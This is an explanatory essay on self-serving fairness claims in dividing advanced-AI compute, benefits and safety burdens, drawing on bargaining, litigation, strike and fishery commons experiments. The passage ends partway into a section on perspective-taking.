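# Self-serving fairness claims in dividing the compute, benefits and burdens of advanced AI

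## What a self-serving fairness claim is

A self-serving fairness claim is a statement that some division is fair, made by a party that gains from it. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and American officials argue that no country owes a strategic rival its best technology. Chinese officials reply that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. Both arguments have some merit, and each would give the government making it a larger share of the world's computing power than the other argument would.

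These disputes are about compute, benefits and safety burdens. *Compute* is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. It is scarce, and a chip that one developer is using is unavailable to others. The *benefits* are the economic and social gains from AI, along with access to the systems themselves, and *benefit-sharing* means deliberate efforts to spread these across countries. A *safety burden* is whatever a party gives up for safety, such as money, time, sales or capability. When a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time) holds back a model for two more months of testing, it alone bears the burden of the delay, while its rivals keep selling and everyone benefits from the extra safety. Parties want more compute and benefits and a smaller safety burden, but the arguments are much the same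 in all three cases because somebody has to propose a rule.

### Five rules for dividing

An *allocation rule* is a general principle that sets each party's share of a good or a burden. Suppose two countries, Ardia and Belmar, agree to cut their combined compute to 500 units and to pay together for a $100 million safety programme. Ardia has 50 million people, a national income of $3 trillion and 800 units of compute. Belmar has 200 million people, a national income of $1 trillion and 200 units. Of the ten serious AI accidents so far, Ardia's companies caused four and Belmar's caused six.

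| Rule | Formula | Ardia | Belmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per head | compute limit × own population ÷ total population | 100 units | 400 units |
| Existing share | compute limit × own present compute ÷ total present compute | 400 units | 100 units |
| Contribution | bill × own part in causing the problem ÷ all parties' parts | $40 million | $60 million |
| Ability to pay | bill × own income ÷ total income | $75 million | $25 million |
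| Need exemption | zero if income per head is below a set line (here $10,000); the others split the bill | $100 million | $0 |

The existing-share and contribution rules favor Ardia, and the others favor Belmar. But who benefits from the contribution rule also depends on how contributions are measured. Ardia caused 40% of the problem if one counts accidents and 80% if one counts compute in use, so Belmar could also support the contribution rule by counting compute in use.

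Climate diplomats have argued over such rules for decades, under names like "grandfathering" (existing share) and "polluter pays" (contribution). *Who Should Pay for the Response?*, a survey by the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, lists thirteen principles, including four of the five above. The choice of rule can greatly change what a region pays. The IPCC reprints 1998 estimates by Rose and colleagues in which cutting emissions would cost the United States $8.2 billion in 2005 under the existing-share rule and $67.7 billion under the equal-per-head rule. China would pay $3.9 billion under the first rule and gain $25.4 billion under the second.

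### Bias, tactics or principle

When Belmar's negotiators call equal shares per head fair, they may believe it because it suits them. Psychologists call this *self-serving bias*, or egocentric fairness, which is a sincere tendency to judge whatever benefits oneself as fair. The negotiators may instead have knowingly picked the most useful of the available principles, which would make theirs a *tactical fairness claim*. *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, by Lange, Löschel and colleagues, models tactical claims as a bargaining problem in which negotiators push the principles that benefit them more than others, above all those that hurt powerful opponents.

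Or the negotiators may sincerely believe in the principle, and would still support it if Belmar were small and rich. People can easily disagree about principles in good faith. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), researchers agree on how to assess a rule against a given moral criterion, but agree much less on which criterion should apply.

All three explanations can lead to the same claim in a negotiation, so evidence for one over another has to come from changing the circumstances. An experimenter can ask people to choose a division before they know which party they will be. Researchers have tried this "veil of ignorance" method on American and Chinese students dividing climate costs. An experimenter can also swap people's roles and see whether their judgments change. If a claim changes under either treatment, principle alone did not produce it. Neither treatment separates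 bias from tactics, though, because people who sincerely believe their biased claims and people who make claims tactically both change their claims when their interests change.

Rewarding people for accurate guesses helps separate sincere bias from tactical claims. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave students the roles of plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit and rewarded them for accurately guessing what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs still guessed well above defendants. Since the students had no tactical reason to distort these guesses, the remaining gap suggests sincere bias. The test only works when there is a fact to guess, such as a judge's award, and there is no equivalent for who deserves the world's chips.

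Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, avoided this problem. Pairs of students prepared letters for a mailing. Both members of a pair prepared the same number, but Konow credited one of them with more money per letter and told them the difference was arbitrary. The student with the higher credit then divided the joint earnings however he or she liked, and kept 59.2% on average. Konow then unexpectedly asked these students to divide, for a flat fee, the earnings of two strangers whose credits differed in the same way. They gave 55.8% to the stranger in their own former position. Other students, who had never had a stake, split such earnings almost evenly.

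Somebody who takes extra out of plain greed has no motive to give extra to a stranger, so Konow read the 5.8 points above one half as belief and the other 3.4 as undisguised self-interest. *Blind Spots* (Konow 2005) puts the proportions at about 60% and 40%. I would not rely heavily on the exact split.

The students had just written out their reasons for the first decision, so some may have repeated that decision merely to look consistent, which would inflate the share attributed to belief. Konow thinks the method instead understates self-deception.

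A government always knows which country it governs, so the nearest thing to Konow's second task outside the laboratory is to check whether the government is consistent. For example, one could check whether a government that wants compute divided by population also wants fishing quotas divided by population when that would reduce its own quota.

### Two early experiments

The psychologists Messick and Sentis (1979) asked people to imagine that they and another person had worked at the same task, one for seven hours and the other for ten. The seven-hour worker had received $25, and respondents were asked what the ten-hour worker should get. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) report in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* that the average answer was $35.24 when the respondent had worked the ten hours and $30.29 when the other person had.

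The $4.95 gap could arise if about half the short-hours workers favoured equal pay and the rest favoured pay in proportion to hours. Strict proportion would give $35.71, almost exactly what people who imagined working longer asked for. The $30.29 is about midway between that and equal pay of $25. A later study by the same two psychologists fits this explanation. Konow reports that those who had worked seven hours were more than twice as likely to choose equal pay as those who had worked ten. Both groups were applying a respectable rule, and their position influenced which rule they chose.

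These were questionnaires about imaginary money, but Van Avermaet (1974) used real money. Each participant worked on a questionnaire for 45 or 90 minutes, completed three or six sections, and then learned how long another participant had worked and how much that person had finished. The participant received $7 in change, with instructions to keep their share and send the rest to the other person.

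Participants who had worked longer and finished more kept $4.68, almost exactly the two-thirds that a proportional split would give them. Those who had worked less and finished less kept $3.33, which is close to an equal split, though a proportional split would give them $2.33. Participants ahead on time but behind on output kept $3.78, and those ahead on output but behind on time kept $4.18, so a pair with one of each would together want $7.96 out of $7.

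The result is usually interpreted as people choosing whichever standard favoured them, time or output, but this is inferred from the amounts they took. Van Avermaet did not ask anyone to take a *fair* share, as Thompson and Loewenstein point out, so some of the extra may have been ordinary greed.

### Why unequal positions and unclear standards feed the bias

When two people have done the same work for the same time, an equal split is the only obvious answer, which leaves little room for bias. When the parties differ, other answers become possible. Roth and Murnighan (1982) had pairs bargain over 100 lottery tickets, where one player stood to win $20 and the other $5. The $20 player argued for an equal split of the tickets, 50 each. The $5 player argued for getting 80 of the tickets, which would make their expected winnings equal.

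Unclear facts also let people favour themselves in their private judgments. Thompson and Loewenstein suggest that people notice, remember and give weight to whatever favours their side, which they can do only when there are several considerations to choose among. In their first experiment, 42 business students played union and management in a wage dispute after reading the same five-page description. Each privately wrote down the wage that a neutral outsider would call fair. The union side averaged $10.61 and the management side $10.46, and the pairs who disagreed more had longer strikes. In a second experiment, the gap was larger when the students had more background on the dispute and when strikes cost one side more than the other.

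Konow re-examined nine experiments with real money at stake and took a more favourable view of information than that evidence suggests. In one of them, also a lottery-ticket game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. While players knew only their own prize, 69% of agreements split the tickets equally and none equalised expected winnings. Once both players knew both prizes, 17% split the tickets equally and 22% equalised expected winnings. In the $5 and $20 game, the result changed when the player with the smaller prize learned of the difference, but changed little when only the player with the larger prize did.

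The kind of information therefore matters. Facts that let both sides work out a fair share tend to bring settlements closer to it, though they can also give the parties more to quarrel about. A large amount of ambiguous testimony gives each side material for its own case. Konow concludes that ambiguous facts strengthen the bias and that an independent estimate of fair shares weakens it.

*Moral Property Rights in Bargaining* (Gächter and Riedl, 2002) comes close to showing that a clear standard can bring parties together without being the right standard. Ninety students in Vienna played department heads in a firm that had always paid the better performer twice as much as the other, and a general-knowledge quiz decided who that was. The salary budget then shrank, which cancelled the old salaries, and each pair had to bargain over what remained, with neither side having an advantage. Beforehand,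 the students were asked what split a neutral arbitrator would find fair. Quiz winners gave the winner 64.0%, and losers gave the winner 61.6%. The gap is small, probably because everybody had the two-to-one precedent in mind. The precedent no longer had any force, yet only 11% of agreements were equal splits. Gächter and Riedl call such leftover claims "moral property rights", and these are the psychological root of the existing-share rule.

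### Motive and merit

A self-serving claim can still be correct. Any rule that gives people unequal shares favours somebody, including the correct rule, if there is one. If benefiting from a rule disqualified its advocates, Belmar's argument for equal shares per head would fail when Belmar made it but succeed when a disinterested professor made it in the same words.

The experiments have the same limit. The $4.95 gap in Messick and Sentis's study shows that the position people imagined themselves in affected their answers, but not which group had the better answer. It may well have been the group that asked for more money. In Konow's study, uninvolved students divided earnings between people who had prepared different numbers of letters. The students followed the proportions almost exactly, giving 49.4% to a group that had earned 49.1%. By that standard, $35.24 was about right for ten hours'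 work, and the people who imagined working seven hours set the figure too low.

The bias does make a claimant's word worthless as evidence that its claim is fair. If Ardia would have called existing shares fair whatever the arguments, the rest of the world can judge the claim only by the reasons Ardia gives. The same goes for a poor country that asks to be let off a burden. McLaughlin, in a thesis on sharing the costs of climate change, argues that people are entitled to the emissions they need for subsistence, and that beyond this the cost should be shared according to ability to pay. The country's finance minister would gain from using that argument, but anyone who wanted to reject the exemption would still have to answer it.

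## The accident-claim experiments: how bias blocks a settlement

Two people with biased ideas of what is fair can still make a deal if their ideas are close enough. Otherwise, they may reach an *impasse*, a failure to agree even though a deal would leave every party better off. Lawsuits produce many expensive impasses. Kakalik and colleagues (1983) found that only 37 cents of every dollar spent on asbestos suits reached the plaintiffs. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, quoted that figure and asked why such costs do not push more people to settle. They suspected self-serving bias and tested the idea with a miniature lawsuit.

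### A lawsuit with a hidden award

One student plays a motorcyclist who is suing for $100,000 after a collision with a car, and another plays the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, which the researchers condensed from a real Texas case, and each knows the other has read them. A Texas judge who read the same pages awarded the motorcyclist $30,560, but the students do not know that figure.

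*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of lecture notes, describes the payoffs and rules. The driver starts with $10 of real money, and every $10,000 in the case is worth $1 of real money. The pair have 30 minutes, split into six rounds, and both submit a bid at the same time in each round. If the bids overlap, the case settles at the midpoint. If not, each side owes $5,000 in legal fees and they try again. If the pair never settle, they get the judge's award and each side pays $25,000 in fees.

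If the pair settle in the first round for the judge's figure, the motorcyclist gets $3.06 and the driver gets $6.94. If they never settle, the ruling is the same, but the motorcyclist keeps $0.56 and the driver keeps $4.44.

A difference of opinion can cause that. Suppose both sides care only about money and trust their own guess of the award. Settling in the first round saves them a combined $50,000 in fees, so some deal suits both unless the motorcyclist's guess is more than $50,000 above the driver's. Each failed round cuts that saving by $10,000. By the fourth round only $20,000 is left, and by the sixth nothing is, so a deal then suits both only if the motorcyclist expects no more than the driver does. A pair whose guesses are $25,000 apart can settle in any of the first three rounds but not later.

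Before bargaining, each student wrote down what a neutral outsider would call a fair settlement, then a best guess of the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. When the researchers first used the case, on 160 students, the motorcyclists guessed $38,953 on average and the drivers $24,426. The real award was between the two, so each side erred in its own favour, by about $8,400 and $6,100 respectively. The two sides' figures for a fair settlement differed even more, by $17,709. In that experiment, too, pairs with larger gaps were less likely to settle.

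### Learning the role before or after the evidence

That last result does not prove that bias blocks settlements. Combative people might both guess in their own favour and refuse to compromise. To rule this out, the researchers had to vary the bias independently of people's personalities.

A 1995 experiment varied when students learned their role. In one version they learned it first, then read the testimony, made their guesses and bargained. In the other they read the testimony and made their guesses first, and learned their role only just before bargaining. Both groups had the same evidence and fees, and everyone knew their role by the time they bargained, so the groups differed only in whether they knew it when they read the testimony and made their guesses.

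Babcock and colleagues later reported that the students who learned their role late showed no self-serving bias and settled more successfully. Combativeness cannot explain the difference, because combative people would have been just as combative in either version. Autor adds that, in the same data, the timing no longer seems to matter after controlling for how far apart the two sides' perceptions were. That is what one would expect if the timing affected settlement through the bias.

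The design assumed that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) supports this with a computer-laboratory replication. Participants who knew their role early settled less often, and the weight they gave to each side's legal arguments accounted for the entire effect.

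But the effect was substantially smaller than in 1995. Hippel and Hoeppner also ran a Bayesian replication analysis, which broadly compares how well the new data fit the original effect with how well they fit no effect. The data fit "no effect" much better. Hippel and Hoeppner attribute this to the much smaller effect and still call the replication a success. The direction of the effect is probably right, but the size of the 1995 effect is not a reliable guide to other settings. Another well-known experiment on self-serving beliefs has held up worse. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated it with a larger sample and did not find the main results. If anything, people's beliefs leaned the other way.

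### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Keeping people ignorant of their role is of little use as a remedy, since a driver who has hit a motorcyclist knows from the outset who the defendant will be. In 1997 Babcock and colleagues therefore tried a remedy that people can use when they already know their role.

They gave the same case to 98 MBA students at Chicago and Pennsylvania, who bargained for points towards their grade in a negotiation class. After reading the case, 23 of the 49 pairs received an extra paragraph. It explained that litigants often overlook the weak points in their own case and are then surprised by the ruling, because plaintiffs tend to get less than they expect and defendants tend to pay more. It then asked each student to "list the weaknesses in your own case". The other side never saw these lists.

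| | 26 pairs without the list | 23 pairs with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average rounds to settle (failure counts as seven) | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal fees, both sides together | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Motorcyclist's guess of the award minus driver's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

These are large effects for one paragraph and a few minutes of writing. Nine of the 26 pairs without the list failed to settle, as did one of the 23 pairs with it, so the main result rests on ten failures. Those ten pairs had started with guesses $41,800 apart on average, against $6,562 for the pairs that settled. By the arithmetic above, a gap of $41,800 leaves room for a deal only in the first round. Given how much the 1995 effect shrank on replication, the effect of the list might well shrink too.

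The listing pairs still differed in their guesses about the award, but the driver was now as likely as the motorcyclist to have the higher guess. The size of the difference also no longer predicted how long a pair took to settle. This is a little odd, because a motorcyclist who expects far more than the driver should still be hard to satisfy. Besides correcting people's guesses, writing down why they might lose may have made them more willing to compromise.

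*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports an earlier test in which telling bargainers about the bias changed neither its size nor the rate of settlement. The bargainers believed what they were told and expected their opponents to be biased, but they seemed to think that they were immune themselves.

The failure of the earlier warning helps answer an objection to the 1997 result. The extra paragraph told each side in which direction it was likely to be wrong, so the students could have simply moved their guesses that way. But if a hint were enough, the earlier warning should have had some effect too. This inference is not conclusive because it compares two separate experiments. A third group that got the paragraph without the request for a list would have settled the matter.

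Babcock and colleagues think listing the weak points of one's own case works where warnings fail because people neglect the evidence against themselves unless something makes them attend to it. They point to research on other errors of judgment, such as overconfidence, where writing down counterarguments helped and warnings did not. Also, a warning helps only people who accept that they are biased, whereas anyone can list the weak points of their case while still believing they are fair.

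### Strikes, with no judge to predict

In the accident case the two sides can disagree about a fact, namely what the judge decided. The wage disputes that Thompson and Loewenstein staged had no judge, and the two sides differed only over what was fair. In the first one, where pairs who disagreed more had longer strikes, the fitted line was:

strike days = 5.4 + 13.6 × (union's fair wage − management's fair wage, in dollars)

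A pair whose ideas of a fair wage were ten cents further apart could expect to strike for about 1.4 days longer. This difference accounted for 24% of the variation in strike length. The students wrote down their fair wages before bargaining, so the strikes cannot have caused the disagreement. But the study did not vary the bias experimentally, so a combative personality is again a possible explanation for both the disagreement and the longer strikes.

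In the second experiment, 90 pairs played a teachers' union and a school board bargaining over a salary between $24,000 and $26,000. Only four pairs avoided a strike, and the average strike lasted 9.9 days. More than half of the pairs then settled within $100 of $25,000, the midpoint of the range, which either side could have proposed on the first day.

Half of the pairs gave their idea of a fair salary before bargaining and the other half gave it afterwards. The union and board sides were $354.65 apart beforehand and $170 apart afterwards. Thompson and Loewenstein suggest that either negotiating reduces the bias, or people who have struck for days and accepted less than they wanted adjust their idea of fairness to fit what they got. The second explanation seems likelier, because the pairs bargained by exchanging proposals, which gave them little chance to persuade each other. The fishery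 experiments bear on whether real discussion does better. Among pairs asked before bargaining, the gap predicted the length of the strike quite well (a correlation of 0.50), but among pairs asked afterwards it hardly did (0.07).

Unequal strike costs had a more lopsided effect than Thompson and Loewenstein had predicted. The two sides' estimates of a fair salary differed by $403.79 when a strike cost the board more, $216.90 when it cost both the same, and only $163.55 when it cost the teachers more. Background information widened the gap and made pairs less likely to settle at exactly $25,000 (22% did, against 43% of those without it), but it did not make strikes longer. The evidence that extra information increases the bias is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prolongs conflict.

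After the bargaining, Thompson and Loewenstein gave the students who had the background information a surprise recall test. On average, they remembered 4.18 facts that supported their own side and 3.52 that supported the other. But they did not rate their own side's facts as more important, which seems at odds with Hippel and Hoeppner's finding that the weighing of arguments explained all of the bias. The difference matters because reminding people of the other side's facts should help if they have forgotten them, but if they remember and discount them, reminders will do little and may even harden their views.

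Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) looked for the same bias outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. They asked representatives of both sides which other school districts they considered comparable to their own, since negotiators commonly argue from what comparable teachers earn. Both sides made self-serving choices, and the researchers link this bias to strikes. Choosing whom to compare oneself with is much like choosing an allocation rule, and reasonable people can likewise disagree about it.

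This is the only one of these studies in which people negotiated their actual pay, but it also provides the weakest evidence about causes. Autor notes that the representatives may have answered the survey strategically, giving the list they would use at the bargaining table. He also notes that a third factor, such as years of bad relations in a district, could have produced both the lopsided comparisons and the strikes.

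### Arguing a side and coming to believe it

The students in the accident case bargained on their own behalf, whereas diplomats and company lawyers argue for somebody else. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) tested whether people who argue for somebody else keep their private judgment unbiased, using 391 law students at two leading American law schools.

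The students worked in groups of three on a real insider-trading case, *U.S. v. Newman*. One argued for the government before a mock Supreme Court, one for the defendant, and one played a justice. In most terms they learned their role in class, read a short text for up to half an hour and then argued for ten minutes. Immediately afterwards they predicted in an anonymous survey which side would win. Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted a government win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the justices.

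This gap appeared within about 40 minutes, on a question of law, among people trained largely to see both sides of such questions. Every group had also just heard both arguments, but this did not bring the two advocates into agreement. In one term Spamann assigned the roles five days ahead, and the gap was about as large as in the other terms, so the bias seems to appear early and then stay about the same.

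Spamann also tested a reminder, which a random half of the students in two terms read before predicting, that they should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder, against 31 for the other students who had learned their role in class. Only 51 advocates saw the reminder, too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but the result is consistent with the earlier failure of warnings. Spamann mentions one other remedy that has worked, in which Schweizer (2018) had people estimate the components of a probability separately and then showed them what their estimates implied.

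The students had little reason to fake their predictions, because the survey was anonymous and they had finished arguing. It is harder to say what persuaded them, because they both read the case with their role in mind and argued it aloud, and the design cannot separate the two effects. Spamann notes that a 30-point gap is consistent with 70% of the students being entirely unbiased. This might be good news for a negotiating team if it could identify its unbiased members.

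### From students to governments and firms

The evidence does not support the common objection that professionals would be less biased than the students in these experiments. Babcock, Farber and colleagues (1995), in *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes*, found excessive optimism only among people assigned a role in which they had extensive experience. Babcock and colleagues explain that practice would teach litigants little. A litigant would have to go to trial repeatedly and do worse than expected each time, and even then would probably conclude that the judges were unfair. Governments that negotiate over compute get even less feedback, because no judge rules on who was right.

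The larger difference is that a negotiation over chips has no judge. In the 1997 experiment, listing the weaknesses in their own case sharply narrowed the gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's ruling, but the experiment does not establish that it also changes what people consider *fair*. The strike experiments are therefore the closer analogy to a negotiation over chips, and nobody tested listing weaknesses in them. The effect on settlement is more encouraging, since the students who made lists settled far more often, and better guesses do not seem to be the only reason.

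A student bargaining over a grade also has no constituents. A minister who thinks an offer is reasonable may still have to reject it because voters or a parliament would not accept it, and private reflection does not change that. Companies and governments also bargain repeatedly, so they may refuse a decent offer to avoid setting a precedent. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge both problems but have no data on either. An outsider who watches such a negotiation fail therefore cannot assume that bias caused the failure.

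Real negotiations also usually involve more than two parties and more than one issue. Additional parties bring more incompatible ideas of fairness to reconcile, but additional issues can make agreement easier because each side can give way on what it cares about least. The accident case leaves no room for such trades because the parties negotiate only a single sum.

Another concern is *demand effects*, in which subjects behave as they think the experimenter wants. Students who play a plaintiff may inflate their guesses because they think plaintiffs do that. The researchers paid for accurate guesses and tied results to money or grades to discourage this, which probably helps, although the sums were small. Demand effects could also make the remedy look more effective than it is, since the 1997 paragraph made the experimenters' hopes fairly plain. Still, the students in that experiment had to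 settle on terms that affected their own grades, which gave them a strong reason not to settle just to please the experimenters.

Babcock and colleagues suggest that American courts could build the exercise into the pretrial conferences they already have the power to order. Nobody can order a government to do it. Privacy would also be harder to guarantee, because the other side, or a newspaper, would want a ministry's written list of the weak points in its own position. But a government can try the exercise without anyone's permission, and the whole procedure fits on one sheet of paper, which it can destroy afterwards.

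## The fishery experiments: what discussion does to claims on a shared resource

The two sides in the accident case only had to divide a bill. People who share a fish stock have a harder problem, because the stock shrinks while they argue. Each gains by catching more, but if they all catch more, the fish run out. Social scientists call this a *commons dilemma*. Wade-Benzoni, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (1996), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness in Asymmetric, Environmental Social Dilemmas*, used one to test whether half an hour of discussion changes what people think they deserve.

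### Four fishing associations

In this study, 180 business students worked in groups of four, and each student represented an association of shark fishers. *Biased Social Perceptions of Knowledge* (Lee, Moeller and colleagues, 2015), which later used the same exercise, lists the four associations as those of large commercial fishers, small commercial fishers, competition anglers and fishing tour operators. Together they catch 5,000 metric tons, but the stock can sustain only 2,500, so the industry has to halve its catch.

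That target does not settle who should give up what. Here are two possible answers, in tons:

| Association | Present catch | Everyone halves | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial | 2,000 | 1,000 | 625 |
| Small commercial | 1,500 | 750 | 625 |
| Competition anglers | 1,000 | 500 | 625 |
| Tour operators | 500 | 250 | 625 |

If every association halves its catch, each keeps its existing share. This suits the large commercial fishers, who would lose more than two-thirds of their catch under an equal split. The tour operators can reply that whoever caught the most did the most damage, but an equal split would let the tour operators catch more than they do now while the shark population is collapsing. The associations also differ in how much they will depend on the sharks in future, which gives each of them another argument.

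Wade-Benzoni and colleagues put 124 of the students in 31 groups with unequal roles like these and the other 56 in 14 groups with equal roles. Each group then had 30 minutes of discussion with no set agenda or procedure. Members could propose anything, but their promises were not binding.

### How biased the claims were

The researchers asked the students what catch would be fair and used the answers to calculate an egocentrism score. The score is the share a student calls fair for their own association, divided by the average share the other students call fair for it. A score of 1 means no bias. If the representative of the small commercial fishers thinks they deserve 36% of the catch, and the other three students would on average give them 30%, the score is 36 ÷ 30, or 1.2.

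The score measures only disagreement, so a fair-minded representative would also score above 1 if the other three players were the biased ones. But when the average across all the roles is above 1, people on the whole claim more for themselves than others would allow them.

| | Unequal roles | Equal roles |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the talk | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| Score after the talk | 1.09 (different students) or 1.15 (same students) | 1.03 |
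| Total catch | about 3,436 tons | 2,614 tons |
| Sustainable catch | 2,500 tons | 2,500 tons |

Discussion reduced the bias in both kinds of group. In the unequal groups, students who answered only after the discussion were about three-fifths less biased than those who answered before it, but students who answered both times became only about a third less biased. The simplest explanation is that people who have written down a figure tend to stand by it. If so, talks will do less to reduce the bias of a negotiator who has already announced a fair share. With so few groups, the difference could also be chance.

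The gap also roughly halved in Thompson and Loewenstein's second strike experiment, so free discussion does not seem to reduce the bias much more than haggling does. The fishery result is easier to interpret, though, because the players had no deal to get used to.

The 1.14 for equal roles is odd, because an equal split should have been obvious to everyone. Half an hour of discussion nearly eliminated this bias, but more of it remained in the unequal groups, where there was no obvious answer to agree on.

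### What happened to the fish

The unequal groups went on to catch 37% more than the stock could bear, and the equal groups less than 5% more.

The bias that remained after the talk seems too small to explain the unequal groups' catch. If each association had taken exactly the share it considered fair of a 2,500-ton total, the four would have landed roughly 2,700 tons, given their score of 1.09. They landed about 700 tons more. The same calculation for the equal groups gives a little under 2,600 tons, which is about what they caught. Some students in unequal roles may have thought the total should be higher than 2,500 tons, which a score based on shares would miss. Others may have taken more than they thought was fair.

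At least some of the large commercial fishers took more than they thought was fair. In that role, the size of the catch was not significantly related to the size of the bias, and some of the students who played it said that their incentives had overridden their view of what was fair. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect a shared resource by correcting people's sense of fairness, because the large commercial fishers start with 40% of the catch. If they had kept all 2,000 tons while everyone else halved their catch, the total would have been 3,500 tons.

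The study shows that talk changed what people *called* fair, but it cannot show whether talk reduced the catch, because every group talked. Comparing the 3,436 tons with the original 5,000 does not answer that question either, because the instructions told everybody that the industry had to cut back.

### Talk between unequal users

Other experiments did include groups that were not allowed to talk. In *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas*, a review of the psychological research, Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002) report that groups consistently cooperate more when their members can communicate. They also cite an experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1998) in which e-mail worked as well as talking face to face on simple tasks but not on complex ones. So talk probably reduced the catch in the fishery too. But much of this research used players in identical positions, who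 have less to argue about.

Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994), in *The role of communication in resolving commons dilemmas*, explain why differences between users make agreement harder. People who share a resource have to agree on how much to take in total and on a rule for dividing it. If they are all identical, any sensible rule gives everyone the same amount, so they mainly have to agree on the total. If some can take more than others, a rule that suits one user leaves another worse off, and the dispute over shares can break the agreement about the total.

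Hackett and colleagues gave players unequal capacities in three versions of their experiment. In the first, capacities were assigned at random and everybody knew who had what. In the second, players bought their capacities at an auction, again with full information. In the third, capacities were random and players had incomplete information, with some knowing more than others. The auction version is relevant to fairness claims because a large user who paid for their capacity has an argument that one who got it by luck does not. Discussion still raised the groups' joint earnings despite the unequal capacities.

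Unequal groups that talk may not choose the division that gives the group the most money, though. Suppose Ann and Bob have $10 each and can put any part of it into a joint project. Every dollar in the project pays Ann 90 cents and Bob 30 cents, whoever put it in. If both put in everything, Ann ends up with $18 and Bob with $6, for a total of $24. Bob would have been better off keeping his $10. If Ann puts in $10 and Bob $2.50, each ends up with $11.25, but the total falls to $22.50.

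Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2017), in *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*, studied groups with this kind of conflict, in which members gained different amounts from cooperating. Almost all groups agreed on a rule under which people contributed something. Most either put equality ahead of the largest total or compromised between the two. That seems reasonable, but it means agreement between unequal parties can reduce the group's total gains even when the discussion has gone well.

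### Pledges in a climate game

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested a more limited kind of communication, closer to what governments do at climate summits. Players with unequal amounts of money contributed to a common fund over several rounds. If the group reached a fixed target, everybody kept the money they had left. If it fell short, there was a 50% chance that they would all lose it. In some groups, players could also make non-binding pledges about their contributions.

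Inequality made groups less likely to reach the target, and communication made them much more likely to reach it. Successful groups tended to even out the inequality during the game, and their rich players signalled early that they were willing to pay more. The link between early signals and success is a correlation, so the signals may have persuaded the other players, or they may just show which groups had generous rich players.

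The evidence on inequality is less settled than this one game suggests. In related experiments where players also had to reach a threshold together, Rapoport and Suleiman (1993) and Bernard and colleagues (2011) found that groups with unequal means contributed less, but Croson and Marks (2001) found no significant effect.

The rules of the climate game help explain why a mere announcement could work. Suppose the group is $6 short in the last round and one player has $20 left. If nobody pays, that player has a 50% chance of losing everything and so keeps $10 on average. Paying the missing $6 leaves $14 for certain. The player would like somebody else to pay, but would rather pay than see the group fail. People in this position mostly need to know who is going to put in what, which they can learn from pledges.

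A fisher's position is different, because another ton of shark is profitable whatever the rest of the fleet does. When the time comes to keep a pledge to leave that ton in the sea, doing so goes against the fisher's interest. Pledges are therefore likely to be weaker in a pure commons dilemma than in a game with a known threshold for catastrophe. They do not always work in climate games either. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) modelled a game on the pledge-and-review system of the 2015 Paris climate agreement and found non-binding pledges ineffective even when players reviewed one another's.

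*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) describes another climate game, in which players could communicate how they felt and how they thought things were going. Groups did better when they could do this, even when their members came from different cultures. Communication had no effect on genuine free riders, but it made cooperative players less inclined to give up when the group fell behind. It would presumably have had as little effect on the large commercial fishers who said that incentives had overridden fairness as it had on the free riders.

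### Getting to know the other side

Discussion may reduce bias because people claim less from others once they feel they know them. Lee and colleagues looked for evidence of this by running the fishery exercise again with 85 MBA students, who also had 30 minutes to talk and could not make explicit agreements about their catch.

Afterwards the students said what catch would be fair for each association. On average they gave their own association 26.9% of the total. If the four roles were evenly filled and everybody agreed, the average would be 25%, so the students claimed about 8% more than that. Wade-Benzoni and colleagues found a similar 9% in unequal groups after discussion. The similarity is reassuring because the two studies were almost twenty years apart and calculated bias slightly differently.

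The students also rated how much they knew about the other members of their group, such as their honesty and their goals, and how much the others knew about them. Those who thought that they and the others knew more about each other claimed less than others in the same role. So did those who thought they knew more about the others than the others knew about them. Lee and colleagues explain the second result by suggesting that people fear exploitation less when they think they know the other side better than it knows them. In a separate experiment with pairs of strangers, people who thought they had learned more about their partner than their partner had learned about them also rated the partner as nicer and easier to talk to.

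These effects are modest. Each kind of perceived knowledge accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in bias that the other leaves unexplained. The fishery study measured a feeling of knowing people as a stand-in for rapport, and did not vary that feeling experimentally. Students who liked one another from the start may have talked more easily and claimed less, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The results therefore don't justify advising delegations to spend the first day of a summit on personal questions, although doing so would probably do no harm.

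### Imagining the other side

Negotiation manuals often recommend an easier substitute for discussion, *perspective-taking*, which means deliberately considering the situation from the other party's point of view. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, found that it makes people's stated judgments of fairness less self-serving but can lead them to take more.

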